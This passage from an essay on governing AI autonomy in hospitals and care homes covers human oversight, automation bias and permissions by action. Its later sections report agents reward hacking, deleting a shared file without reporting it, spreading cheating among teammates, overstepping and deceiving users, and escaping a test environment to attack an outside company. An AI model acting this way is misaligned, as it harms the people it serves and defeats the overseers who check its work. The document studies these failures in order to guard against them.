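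Critics argue that participation without power only lends approval to what an institution already intends to do. Sörgel and colleagues accept that it can be a smokescreen that gives participants no real influence. The danger is greatest when organisers hope to make people accept a product. *Planning cells in technology research and development* observes that such organisers may regard a rejection as a failure of the exercise. A company could then tell a works council or a patients' group that "the public" has been heard, and treat further objections as unreasonable.

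Defenders reply that non-binding advice can still change the criteria for a decision. The British juries offer some support for this. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute drew on them for their 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, which tells organisations to consider context. An adviser who changes a rule used by thousands of organisations may have more influence than a committee member who can block one purchase.

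Sörgel and colleagues add that participation can be right in itself, because people should be able to influence decisions that affect them. If so, it would have value even without measurable effects. This is a good reason to hear people, but a jury of 24 hears only 24 of them. A hospital with 100,000 patients would still need to give the others a way to complain or refuse.

The critics are right about exercises that begin after the important choices have been made, or whose sponsor can ignore the findings without responding. Their objection is weaker when the decision-maker has not yet chosen the criteria and promises in advance to respond to the findings. Dutch care homes already have to explain in writing why they reject a client council's advice, so a duty to respond is workable.

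In the prescription example, a hospital could ask a jury to define what counts as a serious error before the test begins and say which drugs should always need a pharmacist's check. The hospital would publish its reply within, say, 60 days, with a reason for each recommendation it rejected. The patients and staff who hold the veto could then ask for those reasons before agreeing to remove the check.

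## Checking that people still oversee the machine, and changing the level

A hospital may require a doctor to approve every order that its AI scribe drafts. If the doctors gradually stop reading the drafts, the software runs almost unsupervised, even though nobody has changed its permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which covers the testing of AI agents, notes that when approval is only a formality, an agent's real autonomy level is higher than its settings indicate. Whoever sets the level therefore has to keep checking the people as well as the software.

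### What a falling catch rate costs

Suppose the scribe drafts 20,000 orders a year and gets 1% of them wrong, or 200. If doctors catch 80% of the wrong orders, 40 get through. If their catch rate falls to 40%, 120 get through, even though the software is as accurate as before.

Better software can leave patients worse off if doctors check it less carefully. Suppose 200 orders a year are wrong and doctors catch 80% of them, so 40 reach patients. An update then halves the number of wrong orders to 100, but doctors relax because they see fewer mistakes, and they catch only 40%. Now 60 wrong orders reach patients each year.

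Even careless approval stops some errors, but doctors can also reject correct orders. If they rejected 2% of the 19,800 correct drafts, they would delay or lose 396 good orders a year, nearly twice the number the software got wrong. To judge how useful the approval step is, a hospital needs to know how often doctors catch wrong orders and how often they reject correct ones.

### Why approvers miss errors

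The closest real parallel is a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary-care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average and that only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy. At the same miss rate, about 133 of the scribe's 200 wrong orders would get through, though a small simulation with such a high share of faulty drafts can't predict the rate on a real ward.

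Training may not prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

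People can also assume that nothing is wrong because a machine hasn't flagged anything. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in the British health service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at those images slightly less when using AI. The researchers chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the overall effect in ordinary screening would be much smaller.

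Withholding doubtful advice does not fully solve the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned 259 clinicians to see an AI's wrong predictions or to have them withheld. Withholding them helped overall, but clinicians who got no prediction were more likely to leave patients who needed treatment untreated. Night carers who use a bedside monitor may likewise be tempted not to act when its app gives no alert.

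Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, when experts did realistic tasks. Many of the results showing stronger evidence of bias came from online workers with little reason to be careful. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the AI's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, but the supervising cardiologists usually noticed them, and doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall.

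Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a person can check its output with little effort. A doctor can recheck a marked spot on a scan in seconds, while checking a complete diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. Sánchez's idea is still a hypothesis, but there is good evidence that effort matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and corrected fewer of its errors when correcting took extra work. It is therefore a poor choice to use an AI scribe that signs every preselected draft with one click but makes the doctor open a menu to remove one.

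Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. For a few dangerous drugs, the scribe could prompt the doctor to enter a dose before it displays the draft. Explanations may also help. In a study reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw the AI's answer first followed wrong advice in 36.1% of manipulated cases, and in 17.8% when a heatmap showed which part of the image had influenced the AI. But Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer, so a hospital should test any explanations with its own staff.

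### How oversight wears down

Alert fatigue develops when people receive so many false or trivial alarms that they start to ignore them or answer slowly. A sepsis model used by hundreds of American hospitals shows how this can happen. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who ignored an alert would usually have been right, so telling nurses to pay more attention would not have solved the problem.

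Care homes could look for this in records they already have. The supplier's figure for bedside monitors is four alerts an hour, one of which leads to a visit. At that rate, carers would assess about 30 alerts in a ten-hour night that needed no visit. If response times on the manager's dashboard lengthened over six months, the home would have a reason to change the alert settings or add staff before a resident lay on the floor for an hour waiting for help.

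Requests for approval can tire people in the same way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, because agents produce more than anyone can read and give people fewer chances to practise the work themselves.

Some of the best evidence of how human oversight changes over time comes from software development. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, completing 11,429 reviews over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between their first and last tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. But the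 study had no direct measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, some of the extra approvals were justified.

Staff may also lose the skill to do or check the work without help. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight growths that might become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. When they worked without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou cautions that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

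A larger Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find this loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The margin of error allows a fall of roughly five percentage points, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss. Hospitals have good reason to check whether doctors are losing skill, but not yet to assume that they are.

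### Testing the approvers

A hospital can measure its catch rate by planting errors in some of the scribe's drafts. The software must stop the planted errors from reaching a patient, even if a doctor approves them. Doctors should know that these tests happen, but not which drafts are part of them. The errors also have to resemble real ones, since almost any approver would notice a dose a thousand times too large, and the measured catch rate would be too high.

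If doctors catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. In the example, that means 56 to 108 wrong orders a year could be getting through. With 200 planted errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%, or 66 to 94 wrong orders. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many planted errors. A small test can show that approval has collapsed, but it can't reliably distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 60%.

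Rechecking approved orders is less efficient. At a catch rate of 60%, 80 of the roughly 19,900 approved orders would be wrong, so a pharmacist who rechecked 500 of them would find about two. But those would be real errors and could include kinds that nobody thought to plant, so a hospital should both plant errors and recheck some approved orders.

### What to log

For each draft, the log should record the software version, what the doctor could see, how long she had the draft open, whether she accepted, changed or rejected it, and any later correction. It should also record who changed a setting and when.

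The time measured has to be the time spent reading, not the delay before a review. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median delay before a code review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer in a queue, while the number of comments fell. A hospital that measured only the delay might conclude that its doctors had become more careful. Approving five drafted orders in two seconds, however, is strong evidence that nobody read them.

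Override rates are harder to interpret. If the scribe is wrong 1% of the time, doctors who catch 80% of its errors reject 0.8% of drafts for that reason, and doctors who catch 40% reject 0.4%, so both rates are close to zero. Sánchez notes that a very low rate can mean uncritical acceptance, an accurate model, easy cases or software that makes disagreement difficult, and that a high rate may come from alert fatigue. If the rate is low, the hospital should plant some errors to test whether doctors are still checking, because the rate alone doesn't prove they have stopped.

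When people observe the machine instead of approving its actions, the log has to cover how they take control. *Agent Reliability Profiles* recommends measuring how long a person takes to respond to a request for help and regain competent control, and recording what the agent does in the meantime. For the factory's parts robot, this could mean timing how long a worker with full arms takes to reach the stop button. If she needs five seconds and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, it travels five metres before she reaches the button.

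These logs also record how fast each person works. Managers should normally see results for a team, and should not use planted errors to discipline individuals. If a doctor expects a penalty for every error she misses, she may reject good orders to protect herself.

### When to raise, lower or end a permission

The written permission should state the conditions for changing the level before the system goes into use, when nobody yet depends on the time it saves. The scribe's permission might look like this:

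| Change | What triggers it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A likely serious error, or nobody on duty who can supervise | Anyone who uses the system, supervises it or is exposed to it |
| Lower level | A catch rate below the agreed minimum, approvals too fast for reading, or serious harm | The ward manager or the clinical safety lead, immediately |
| Higher level | Good results for staff and software together, including for patients at unusual risk | Managers propose; safety experts can block; patient and staff representatives can veto |
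| Expiry | The agreed date, a new model, a new department or a cut in the stated staffing | Nobody; the scribe returns to a lower level unless someone renews the permission |

The best evidence for raising the autonomy level comes from comparing the whole new arrangement with the current one. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two people. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and took 44% less reading work. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. A hospital can rarely run a trial of that size, but it can test the proposed setting on a few wards and count the errors that reach patients. A record without serious errors is not enough, because the rule of three limits what it can establish and the approvers may have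 missed some errors.

Sometimes the evidence will favour removing a human approval step. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Six written cases are a weak basis for letting software treat patients, but a hospital that found the same pattern in its own tests would need a good reason to keep the doctor's final say.

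People can also review each action more carefully when they have fewer to approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's view that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person. It also cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without approval more often but interrupt them more often. If doctors had to approve only the 2,000 riskiest of the scribe's 20,000 orders, they could spend ten times as long on each. The other 18,000 would need checks afterwards, and the hospital would have to be confident that it had identified the risky ones correctly.

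When a permission has an expiry date, whoever wants it to continue has to make the case for renewing it. Without one, a patient or nurse who doubts the system has to persuade a committee to reopen a settled decision. But if CommonSpirit reviewed each of its 260 tools every year, its committee would have ten renewals to consider at every fortnightly meeting. Annual expiry makes sense for systems that act on patients, while scheduling software could go several years between reviews.

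### Why more people should be able to stop than extend

People can misjudge both when to stop a system and when to extend its autonomy. Suppose ten people work near the parts robot, and each has a 5% chance each month of wrongly deciding that it is unsafe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one stops it needlessly is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plant might lose an hour of deliveries. Now suppose that any of the ten could raise the robot's level, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking this safe. The chance of a mistake would again be about 40%, but the robot would run at an unsafe level until somebody noticed, perhaps after it had injured someone.

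The two decisions also require different knowledge. A worker can see that the robot is heading for a colleague, and a patient can tell that the scribe has listed the wrong medicine, but neither can tell from one event whether the machine is safe enough for more autonomy across thousands of cases. That judgment requires pooled results, and the people who pool them should not be the only ones who benefit from the savings.

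The right to stop a machine can still cause harm if the work depends on it. If a care home has dropped its night rounds and a carer switches off every bedside monitor at 2am, residents have neither monitors nor rounds. The permission should therefore state what replaces the system during a stop, such as hourly rounds, and the home must have enough staff to do them. Staff also need regular practice working without the system. The power to stop it can also depend on a person's position. A resident can switch off her own monitor, but only the senior carer on duty can switch off all the monitors on a corridor.

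Someone could also misuse a stop, for instance to pressure managers during a pay dispute. A time limit reduces this risk. A nurse's stop might last until the end of the next working day, by which time the clinical safety lead must either restart the system with written reasons or lower its autonomy level. The manager whose budget benefits from the system should not be able to restart it alone. Nobody should be punished for an honest stop that proves unnecessary.

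## Deciding for more capable AI agents

A stop button and an expiry date are fairly easy to arrange for a machine with one job, such as drafting orders or carrying parts. A general AI agent can have dozens of jobs. Suppose a hospital uses one agent to discharge patients to care homes. It writes the discharge summary, orders the medicines each patient will take along, books transport and agrees an arrival time with another agent, which works for the care home. (The example is hypothetical.)

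The hospital can't sensibly give this agent the same autonomy level for every task, because a wrongly booked taxi does much less harm than a wrong dose of insulin. The hospital may not notice when the agent gets a new job, such as drafting the staff rota, because a manager could assign it just by typing an instruction.

The agent also takes too many actions for people to approve each one. With 50 discharges a day and 40 actions per discharge, it takes 2,000 actions a day. Checking each action for a minute would take 33 hours, or more than four full shifts. Staff who had to approve all the actions in less time would approve most of them without reading them.

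The model behind the agent can change within weeks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on an OpenAI model, appeared on 28 September. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a safety-testing company's public record of tests, lists GPT-6.2 Astra under 17 November, seven weeks later. In that time, the hospital in the prescription example would handle about 2,700 renewals. Even if none contained a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3/2,700, or 0.11%, and the count would then start again with the new model. One hospital could therefore never show that the error rate was below one in 10,000 unless it pooled results with others or kept the old version.

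Agents could also make arrangements with each other that no person chose. The hospital's agent and the care home's agent might agree on a 9pm arrival, when only two carers are on duty, even though nobody at either institution chose that time.

### Rising capability, uneven conduct

Agents can do far more work alone than they could a year ago. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The index covers remote computer work, so it can't show whether a robot could help a resident out of bed, but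 it does cover the kind of work that makes up most of the discharge agent's job.

The agents' conduct varies much more than one might expect from these scores. Gray Swan measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios, which each model attempts several times. The table shows some of the 20 models' results.

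| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little because the margins of error are wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The large differences matter a lot to a hospital, especially those between models from the same developer. A hospital that approved "Google's agent" without specifying the model could be approving a cheating rate of 8% or 63%.

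These rates come from computer tasks that Gray Swan designed to reveal cheating, so they don't predict how often an agent would cheat on a ward. There is also no single ranking for good conduct. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting "indirect prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A discharge agent that opens letters from outside the hospital also needs to resist such instructions.

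An update can make a model behave better or worse. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. To see what the model would attempt by itself, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such actions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a newer version will behave at least as well as the one it approved.

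Cheating also weakens the evidence a hospital would base its approval on. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, and warns that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test. A clean record of 600 prescription renewals would mean much less if the agent had learned what the checking software looks for.

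AI agents sometimes fail in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An AI model classified about 79% as causing negligible or minor damage and 3.4% as causing severe damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that worked, so the collection shows what can go wrong but not how often.

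### Cheating that spreads

Testing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear when they work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task as specified. Agents that cheated passed anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

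When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

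In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among AI agents. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict on the earlier cheat, compared with 82% when the record marked that cheat as accepted.

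The effect depended on the model and did not always last. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the earlier influence disappeared when a fresh agent took over a new problem with only its predecessor's notes. The experiments used programming tasks, most of them with a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat.

An agent could appear to comply with many hospital rules without doing what they require. Suppose the records system won't close a discharge until someone ticks "medicines explained to patient". If one agent ticks the box without explaining the medicines and the system accepts it, other agents that read the record could copy it. Hospitals should therefore test agents together, on shared records, and ring some patients afterwards to ask what they were told.

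Zheng and colleagues also recommend assessing the whole system. In ExxonMobil's drilling-data system, each component has a capability of C3, but together they reach C4 because they can diagnose a gap and repair it without further instructions. A hospital that approved each component separately could end up with a system that has more autonomy than anyone had approved.

### What workers and the public want

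WORKBank, a database from Stanford University, compares what workers want agents to do with what experts think agents can do. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks, and had 52 AI experts rate how far agents could automate them. Workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks, most often because it would free time for more valuable work. They mainly doubted whether they could trust the results.

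The researchers sorted the tasks into four groups:

| | Experts rate capability high | Experts rate capability low |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers want automation** | Automate | Invest in research |
| **Workers don't want it** | Be cautious | Low priority |

Workers and experts also rated how much human involvement each task should have. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more than the experts considered necessary. Some workers may know about difficulties the experts overlooked, and others may want to keep the parts of a job they enjoy. Both reasons are legitimate, but only the first is evidence that a more autonomous agent would be unsafe, so a hospital should ask its staff which reason applies.

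The experts gave their ratings in the first half of 2025, before agents had reached 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left. Workers' wishes may have changed too, now that more of them have used agents. The survey covered only computer work, and it asked the workers who do each task, not the patients or residents who depend on it.

In October 2024, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum, backed by Meta, in which nearly 900 members of the public in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how AI agents should behave towards their users. Another 1,033 people answered the same questions without joining the discussions, providing a comparison that the Irish and British juries on health AI lacked. Participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users know about this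 memory and can control it.

Several technology companies backed a second forum in late 2025, which had about 500 participants in the United States and India. Participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but more cautious about medical and financial ones, for which they wanted safeguards such as approving an action before the agent takes it. This supports setting permissions by action. But both forums mainly concerned people's own agents. A patient can't change the settings of a hospital's agent that decides when she is discharged, and she may feel differently about it than about an agent that books her holiday. The companies that backed the second forum also sell or use agents, so they have an interest in the results.

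### Permissions by action

The hospital could give the discharge agent a separate permission for each kind of action:

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Draft the discharge summary | Acts alone, but a doctor signs the summary before it leaves the hospital |
| Book or cancel transport | Acts alone, and ward staff can reverse it |
| Order medicines to take along | A pharmacist approves each order |
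| Agree an arrival time | Acts alone within hours set by the care home; otherwise, the home's senior carer approves |
| Take on a new kind of task, or change its own permissions | Forbidden |

If four of the 40 actions in each discharge needed approval, staff would handle 200 approvals a day instead of 2,000. At a minute each, these would take just over three hours.

The hospital shouldn't rely on the agent to recognise those actions. Feng and colleagues point out that this may be difficult for an agent, and that one with bad aims might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky steps. It is safer to build the limits into the systems that receive the agent's requests, so that the pharmacy software rejects any order without a pharmacist's signature. ExxonMobil's drilling-data system has similar controls. It passes the user's identity through to every tool, limits how often the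 agents can repeat a step, and keeps a log that nobody can alter.

Limits on single actions can still allow harm that builds up over many actions. Thirty arrivals in one evening might each fall within the permitted hours, but together they would overwhelm a care home. The permission therefore also needs limits on totals, such as two arrivals an hour.

### Autonomy certificates and expiry

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates" so that institutions don't have to take a developer's word for how an agent behaves. A developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would run its own tests and then issue a digital certificate stating the agent's maximum level. Other agents could read the certificate, so the care home's agent could refuse to deal with an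 uncertified one.

Certificates would help small institutions most, since they can rarely run such tests themselves. In the proposed test, the agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it misses the pass mark, a person gives it more and more help until it succeeds, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. The test could therefore give a low level to an agent that works badly and never asks for help, even though nothing stops it from acting alone. Such an agent would need a lot of assistance to pass. Certifiers should also check directly whether the agent stops when it is supposed to.

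Who pays the certifiers would also matter. Feng and colleagues would allow government bodies, non-profit groups or companies to act as certifiers, and a company that depends on developers' fees has a reason to be lenient. Faisal reports that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for its public ones itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. Certifiers could adopt a similar separation, or be funded by a levy on all developers.

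A certificate would expire if the agent's model, prompts, tools or working environment changed, though renewal could be quicker after a minor update. This is sensible because an agent's conduct can change a lot between versions. But "environment" here means something like a document editor or a shared whiteboard. If the hospital cut its discharge pharmacists from two to one, the certificate would remain valid even though each order would get half as much attention. The hospital's own permission would have to cover staffing changes like this.

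With a new model every seven weeks, a local permission that expired at each change would need about seven renewals a year. No committee could examine the whole system that often. Instead, the committee could keep a fixed set of local test cases, including some that give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and run them on every new version. If the results were as good as before, the permission would continue. Otherwise the agent would drop to a lower level of autonomy until the committee met. The supplier would have to keep the old version running during the tests, unless the new one contained an urgent fix.

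### What local participation can still contribute

A patient in the discharge example might rather reach the care home late than spend another night on a noisy ward. The carers might worry about admitting a confused stranger when only two of them are on duty. A benchmark can't determine how to weigh these concerns. A rule that nobody arrives after 8pm without a carer's agreement doesn't depend on which model runs the agent, so it can stay in place through many updates.

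Citizens' juries and residents' councils should spend their time on lasting rules instead of particular products. Some of their judgements will still go out of date. For example, people who insist on a doctor's approval because they think doctors are more accurate may change their minds if agents become clearly more accurate. Juries should therefore record the reasons for their rules, so that a committee can tell when a reason no longer holds.

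Staff's knowledge of the work also remains useful as agents become more capable, but staff may lose it. A ward nurse knows that transport crews sometimes leave a patient's walking frame behind, and she can have the agent check for it. If agents arrange every discharge for two years, new nurses may never learn such things. Users already have trouble understanding what agents do. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which some people misjudged when they needed to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. Staff representatives will need plain-language records of what agents do, and people will need to keep arranging some discharges themselves.

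The democratic argument for local participation is at least as strong when an institution delegates more to a machine. But an agent that works across several institutions affects people that no single institution's committee represents. A hospital's committee might include patients and nurses, but not the care home staff who receive a discharged patient at night or the resident who will share a room with her. To set rules for these arrivals, the hospital would need the agreement of the homes and their residents' councils.

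### What local bodies cannot see or stop

Participation is slow. The Irish jury took 12 weeks, long enough for a new model to replace the one its members started with before they reported. Agents can also cause trouble faster than people can meet. Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds of work. Local bodies can set rules in advance, but automatic limits have to enforce them, because nobody on a ward can watch 2,000 actions a day.

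*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents in which agents both overstepped their instructions and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A nurse or a patient representative can't do that monitoring during a shift. The hospital needs specialists to do it, and the representatives should have a right to see the findings.

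AI agents can also cause harm outside the building where they are used. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unapproved bulletin board. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. A works council or residents' council can accept a risk for the people it represents, but not for a company in another country. Developers and national regulators have to set the limits on what agents may do to outside computer systems, and local votes should not be able to loosen those limits.

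### Should local bodies be able to set stricter limits?

Whether a local body should be able to tighten national limits is harder to settle. A national regulator might allow agents to arrange arrivals at any hour, and a developer might design its product to do so, but a care home with two night carers could have good reason to refuse arrivals after 8pm. Its staff and residents would bear the consequences of a bad arrival, and they know things about the building that no regulator does. Certificates would allow such rules because they set only a maximum. Researchers could also compare results if homes chose different limits.

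Developers and hospitals can reply that stricter rules have drawbacks for other people. Suppose five of the 50 patients leaving each day would reach their care homes after 8pm. If every home refused late arrivals, five hospital beds would stay occupied overnight, and five people in the emergency department might wait until morning. A hospital that deals with 30 homes might also face 30 different sets of rules, and mistakes would probably occur where the rules conflicted. Suppliers might stop selling to small homes if each wanted its own settings.

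A stricter rule can also be less safe. A ward that had to approve all 2,000 actions would read them less carefully than one that approved 200. A committee that refused every update could keep using Claude Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, instead of Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1%. Local bodies with little technical help could easily make this mistake, because keeping a familiar version feels cautious.

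These objections justify limiting the local power, but not abolishing it. Local bodies could have the right to require approval for more kinds of action, restrict the hours when an agent may act, and demand a minimum number of staff. They could publish each limit, with a reason and a review date, in a standard format that other institutions' agents can read. Choosing the model version would remain a technical decision, open to challenge on the test results. A hospital that thought a care home's limit was harming its patients could appeal to the regulator, which would have to hear from the home's night carers and residents before overturning the limit.
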